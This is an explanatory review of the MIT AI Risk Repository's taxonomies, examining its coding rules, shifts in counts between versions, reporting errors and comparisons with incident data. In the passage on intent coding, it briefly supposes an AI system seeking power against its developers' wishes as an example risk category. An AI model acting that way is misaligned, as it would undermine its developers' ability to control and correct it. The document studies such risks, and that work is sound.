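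The team replies that using an existing scheme saves time and makes the result more coherent, and that coding entries by their exact wording limits the coder's own interpretation. Speed is a fair reason to accept some bias, and Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, likewise suggests that the method may suit urgent policy questions. But speed does not reduce the bias, and other well-made schemes could also have made the result coherent. Coding by exact wording stops a coder from reading too much into an entry, but it doesn't change which categories are available, so a careful coder may still see no reason to propose a new category when an existing one roughly fits.

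On the other hand, Carroll and colleagues found that knowing their model was only a "best fit" helped them avoid forcing findings into it. Something similar seems to have happened here, because 100 entries were enough for the team to add a new domain. The starting framework probably affected how the team grouped topics more than which topics it included.

### What "complete" means

After three rounds, the team considered each taxonomy complete "for the set of risks described in the AI risks database". The team had revised the categories until they fitted those entries, so the fit is not evidence that the categories would fit other risks.

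The Causal Taxonomy is complete in a stronger sense, but only because every factor has an "other" level for anything unclear, so a formal proof of its completeness would be trivial. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) credits Yampolskiy with the view that such a proof is important for a taxonomy, although the 2015 preprint contains no such remark.

The Domain Taxonomy has no "other" category, so new risks that don't fit can reveal gaps. The database has more than doubled since the first version, and the team has added only one subdomain. That is an encouraging sign that the taxonomy is broad enough, but each entry had only one coder, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders can sort new risks reliably. Also, 219 of the 1,725 entries have no Domain Taxonomy code, although the team discarded only 87.

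The late addition of multi-agent risks also shows a limit of building a taxonomy from other people's categories. Yampolskiy had already warned in a 2015 paper that a group of AI systems could be dangerous even if each one was safe. The team built the Causal Taxonomy on that paper, but the warning was one sentence in the discussion of a pathway. Because the team extracted categories, the warning probably never became an entry.

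## How were the entries coded, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Three members of the team sorted the risk entries into the categories of the two taxonomies. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the others where necessary. Slattery and colleagues describe three coding rules:

- The coders took each risk as its source presents it, without guessing what the source's authors meant.
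- For each factor of the Causal Taxonomy (entity, intent and timing), they chose one level. If an entry fitted several levels, such as a risk that arises both before and after deployment, they chose "Other".
- In the Domain Taxonomy, they chose the single most relevant category, even if an entry fitted several. Some entries have a domain but no subdomain.

Each count therefore includes every coded entry once, so the shares add up to about 100%. The coding rules also shift the shares, sometimes by several percentage points.

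### Three examples

"AI may be used to create bioweapons" is an easy entry to code. The team's supplement gives it as an example of the post-deployment level, and the other codes follow from the definitions. The cause is human because a person decides to use the system, and intentional because the weapon is the expected result. The subdomain is 4.2, which covers weapon development. Human, intentional and post-deployment is the most common combination of causes in the database, with 18% of the coded entries.

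A harder entry to code concerns the software toolchain that developers use to build large language models. According to the entry, the toolchain "is complex and could bring threats" to the finished model, but the entry doesn't specify who or what would exploit it. Either a person or an AI system could, so the team coded the entity as "Other". The first rule forbids coders from assuming a human attacker, even if they suspect that human attackers are the usual threat. The domain is easier to code, because the definition of subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities, mentions development toolchains.

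The team's example of a risk that crosses domains is AI-generated disinformation. It could fit Misinformation because it is false, or Malicious actors & misuse because people spread it on purpose. It fits the second better by definition, since subdomain 3.1 covers falsehoods that a system spreads inadvertently and subdomain 4.1 covers disinformation campaigns. Under the single-category rule, an entry coded this way does not count toward the Misinformation total.

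### How the rules shape the totals

Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 5% of the coded entries, partly because of that rule. Subdomain 4.1 holds 6%. If the team had put all of it under Misinformation, that domain would have had about 11%, and Malicious actors & misuse would have fallen from 16% to about 10%. These figures show the largest possible shift, since 4.1 also includes surveillance and censorship.

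Because entries were coded by their wording, the results depend on how much detail a source gives. An early coding guide in the supplement gives three descriptions of the same harm. An AI system that someone "deliberately designed" to be biased is intentional, and one that is "accidentally" biased because of incomplete training data is unintentional. A statement only that AI may be unfairly biased could be either, so it is now coded as "Other".

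A source's wording can also determine whether the entity is coded as human or AI. The team's examples of human causes include choosing poor training data, but a source can describe the same failure as a system developing biases, and the coder has to follow the source's description. In the unfair discrimination subdomain, 71% of entries are coded as caused by AI and 13% as caused by humans, which may partly reflect how authors write about biased systems.

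"Other" combines risks with an unclear cause, risks with several causes and risks caused by something else. It was the code for 20% of entries on entity, 30% on intent and 25% on timing. The timing figure includes the energy use of generative models, which begins in training and continues in use. Only 13% of entries are coded as pre-deployment, but up to 38% could arise at least partly before deployment if those coded "Other" are counted too.

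The intent totals are also hard to interpret because the team defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify whose goal. If an AI system seeks power against its developers' wishes, the outcome serves the system's goal but not theirs. The coders usually went by the system's goal, and 51% of entries in subdomain 7.1, on AI pursuing its own goals, are coded as both AI-caused and intentional. The 35% of all entries coded as intentional therefore include more than human malice. Intentional human action accounts for about 23% of the database, and intentional action by AI systems for at least 8%.

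A risk with a larger share of the entries can also appear in fewer documents. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries and appears in 33% of the documents, while cyberattacks and weapons account for 5% of the entries and appear in 60% of the documents. A few sources probably divide toxic content into many small categories, so the share of documents is a better guide to how widely authors recognise a risk.

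### Entries without a code

The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) by cause and 1,506 (87%) by domain. Excluding the 87 discarded entries, 158 have no causal codes and 132 have no domain. These presumably contained too little information to code, which was the team's reason for leaving 65 entries without causal codes in 2024.

The boundary between these entries and "Other" is unclear, because "Other" is also meant for ambiguous cases. If the team had coded all 158 entries as "Other" for entity, the share of "Other" would have risen from 20% to 28%, while AI would have fallen from 42% to 38% and human from 38% to 34%. AI would still have been the most common cause.

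### How the results changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from August 2024, had causal codes for 668 entries. The table compares its results with those from March 2026.

| Factor | Level | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
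| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

The share of risks attributed to AI changed the most, falling nine percentage points to 42%. The supplement to the 2026 paper still describes AI as the cause of "a majority" of the risks, which was true in 2024 but no longer is.

The later entries must differ from the original ones even more than these totals do. If the original codes stayed the same, about 35% of the newly coded entries have AI as the cause and 41% have humans. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of documents. For example, all the coded entries from a 2024 document by Marchal and colleagues have intentional human causes. But the change to a single coder after the first version may also have contributed. Without entries coded by both the earlier and later coders, we can't separate a change in the literature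 from a change in coding habits.

Another possible cause is the definition of "Other" under entity. The main table of the 2026 paper words it differently from the 2024 version, while the supplement keeps the old definition, that the cause is ambiguous or is neither a human nor an AI system. The published results show no sign that the team recoded older entries to match the new wording. In both versions, 34 of the original documents have at least one human-caused entry, 40 have at least one AI-caused entry and 28 have at least one under "Other". A few changes within a document would not show up in these counts, but a thorough recoding would probably have altered at least one of them.

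Some of the document counts in the 2026 supplement are wrong. It reports human-caused risks in 65 of 74 documents, but its table marks only 63, which matches the 85% it reports. The counts for AI and "Other" are each one too high. The 2024 percentages leave out two documents that had no coded risks, while the 2026 percentages include them. With those two left out of both years, the share of documents with human-caused risks rose from 83% to about 88%.

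### Mentions and actual harm

These percentages are based on mentions in the selected documents, not cases of harm, so adding documents can change them even if the amount of harm stays the same.

A study of how developers describe risks shows how large the difference can be. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared an earlier version of the repository, with 967 entries, with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They used the repository's own domain codes and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, assign the incidents to the same domains. These are their results for five of the seven domains:

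| Domain | Repository entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy & security | 12% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | 17% | 22% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 18% | 4% |

The gap is especially wide for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of the incidents but only 5% of the entries in the current repository. A reader who set priorities by the repository's counts could easily give fraud too little attention.

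The incident figures do not measure how often harm actually occurs either. The database depends on news reports, and Rao and colleagues point out that slow, widespread harms such as growing inequality rarely appear as a single newsworthy event. The 18% for socioeconomic and environmental harms may therefore reflect researchers' attention to problems that incident reports miss.

### How consistent is the coding?

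Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use a second coder or run any test with outsiders, so they have no agreement figure for the coding, although they report such figures for screening.

Some of the repository's findings are hard to interpret. In the subdomain on power centralization, 35% of entries are coded as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as "Other". Slattery and colleagues suggest that a spread like this could mean the literature disagrees about a risk, or that the risk is unusually complex. Inconsistent coding could also produce it, and only a second set of codes could rule that out.

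The percentages for small subdomains are especially sensitive to how individual entries were coded. The AI welfare percentages are all 33% or 67%, so they may come from as few as three entries. If so, recoding one entry would change a share by 33 percentage points.

Better agreement between coders would not solve every problem. When people and AI systems cause a risk together, two coders could agree on "Human" and still leave out the AI system's role. The database also doesn't record interactions between risks. For example, a race between companies might lead to an insecure product, which criminals then use for fraud. The repository can list each of these risks separately, but its codes don't show that one led to another.

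### Evidence from people who reused the taxonomies

In the best available check on the coding, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the repository's entries to the seven domains. It chose the same domain as the team's coder for 83% of them. The macro F1 score, which balances missed entries against wrongly added ones and gives every domain equal weight, was 81%. Always guessing the largest domain would have matched only about a quarter of the entries, so the domain definitions are evidently informative enough to reproduce most of the coding.

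Many of the mismatches involved overlapping domains. One entry describes AI-generated content that spreads false information, discriminates and leaks private data. GPT-4o put it under Misinformation, while the team had put it under Discrimination & toxicity. Rao and colleagues reasonably argue that such cases are not necessarily errors. Still, a different coder could have produced a noticeably different total for Misinformation. The team put fewer than 60 entries in that domain, and GPT-4o put 26 there that the team had coded elsewhere.

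The test compared a language model's codes with one human's, which Rao and colleagues treated as correct, so it cannot measure how well two people would agree. It also covered only the seven domains, and choosing among 24 subdomains is harder. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the Causal Taxonomy, where the coder has to decide what counts as a cause or a goal.

Rao and colleagues also criticise the lack of a standard format for describing risks. Many repository entries are long accounts that mix a failure with its ethical or legal consequences, while developers often write only a few vague words. The researchers recommend that every description specify the situation in which the harm could occur. This would also help coders, who put entries in "Other" when details are missing.

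The repository team's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents by cause, domain and severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the classifier's output agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The page gives no figure for this agreement and refers to a forthcoming article. The page describes severity ratings for 13 types of harm but doesn't specify whether the comparison included the causal and domain codes. Even if it included them, the result would apply to incident reports, which usually describe a particular event, rather than to the repository's entries, which are often abstract.

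The team also used a similar method to classify ways of reducing AI risk. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and built a new taxonomy for them. They tried using language models to speed up the work. According to an earlier report on the same project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the models missed some measures, merged others and occasionally produced ones that were not in the documents. The researchers then checked the whole database against the documents. One of them reviewed every proposed classification, and several cross-checked the results for consistency. These checks went further than the single coding of the risk entries, but the team reports no agreement figure for either.

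Saeri and colleagues classified 815 of the 831 measures (98%), whereas 87% of the risk entries were assigned a domain. A higher share can mean only that the categories are broader. One subcategory, "risk management", covered 125 measures, from engineering analyses to checks on software purchases, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative concluded that it probably needed splitting. The Initiative also warned that where category boundaries are drawn affects how common each category appears. This also applies to the largest risk domain, AI system safety, failures & limitations, which contains 26% of the entries.
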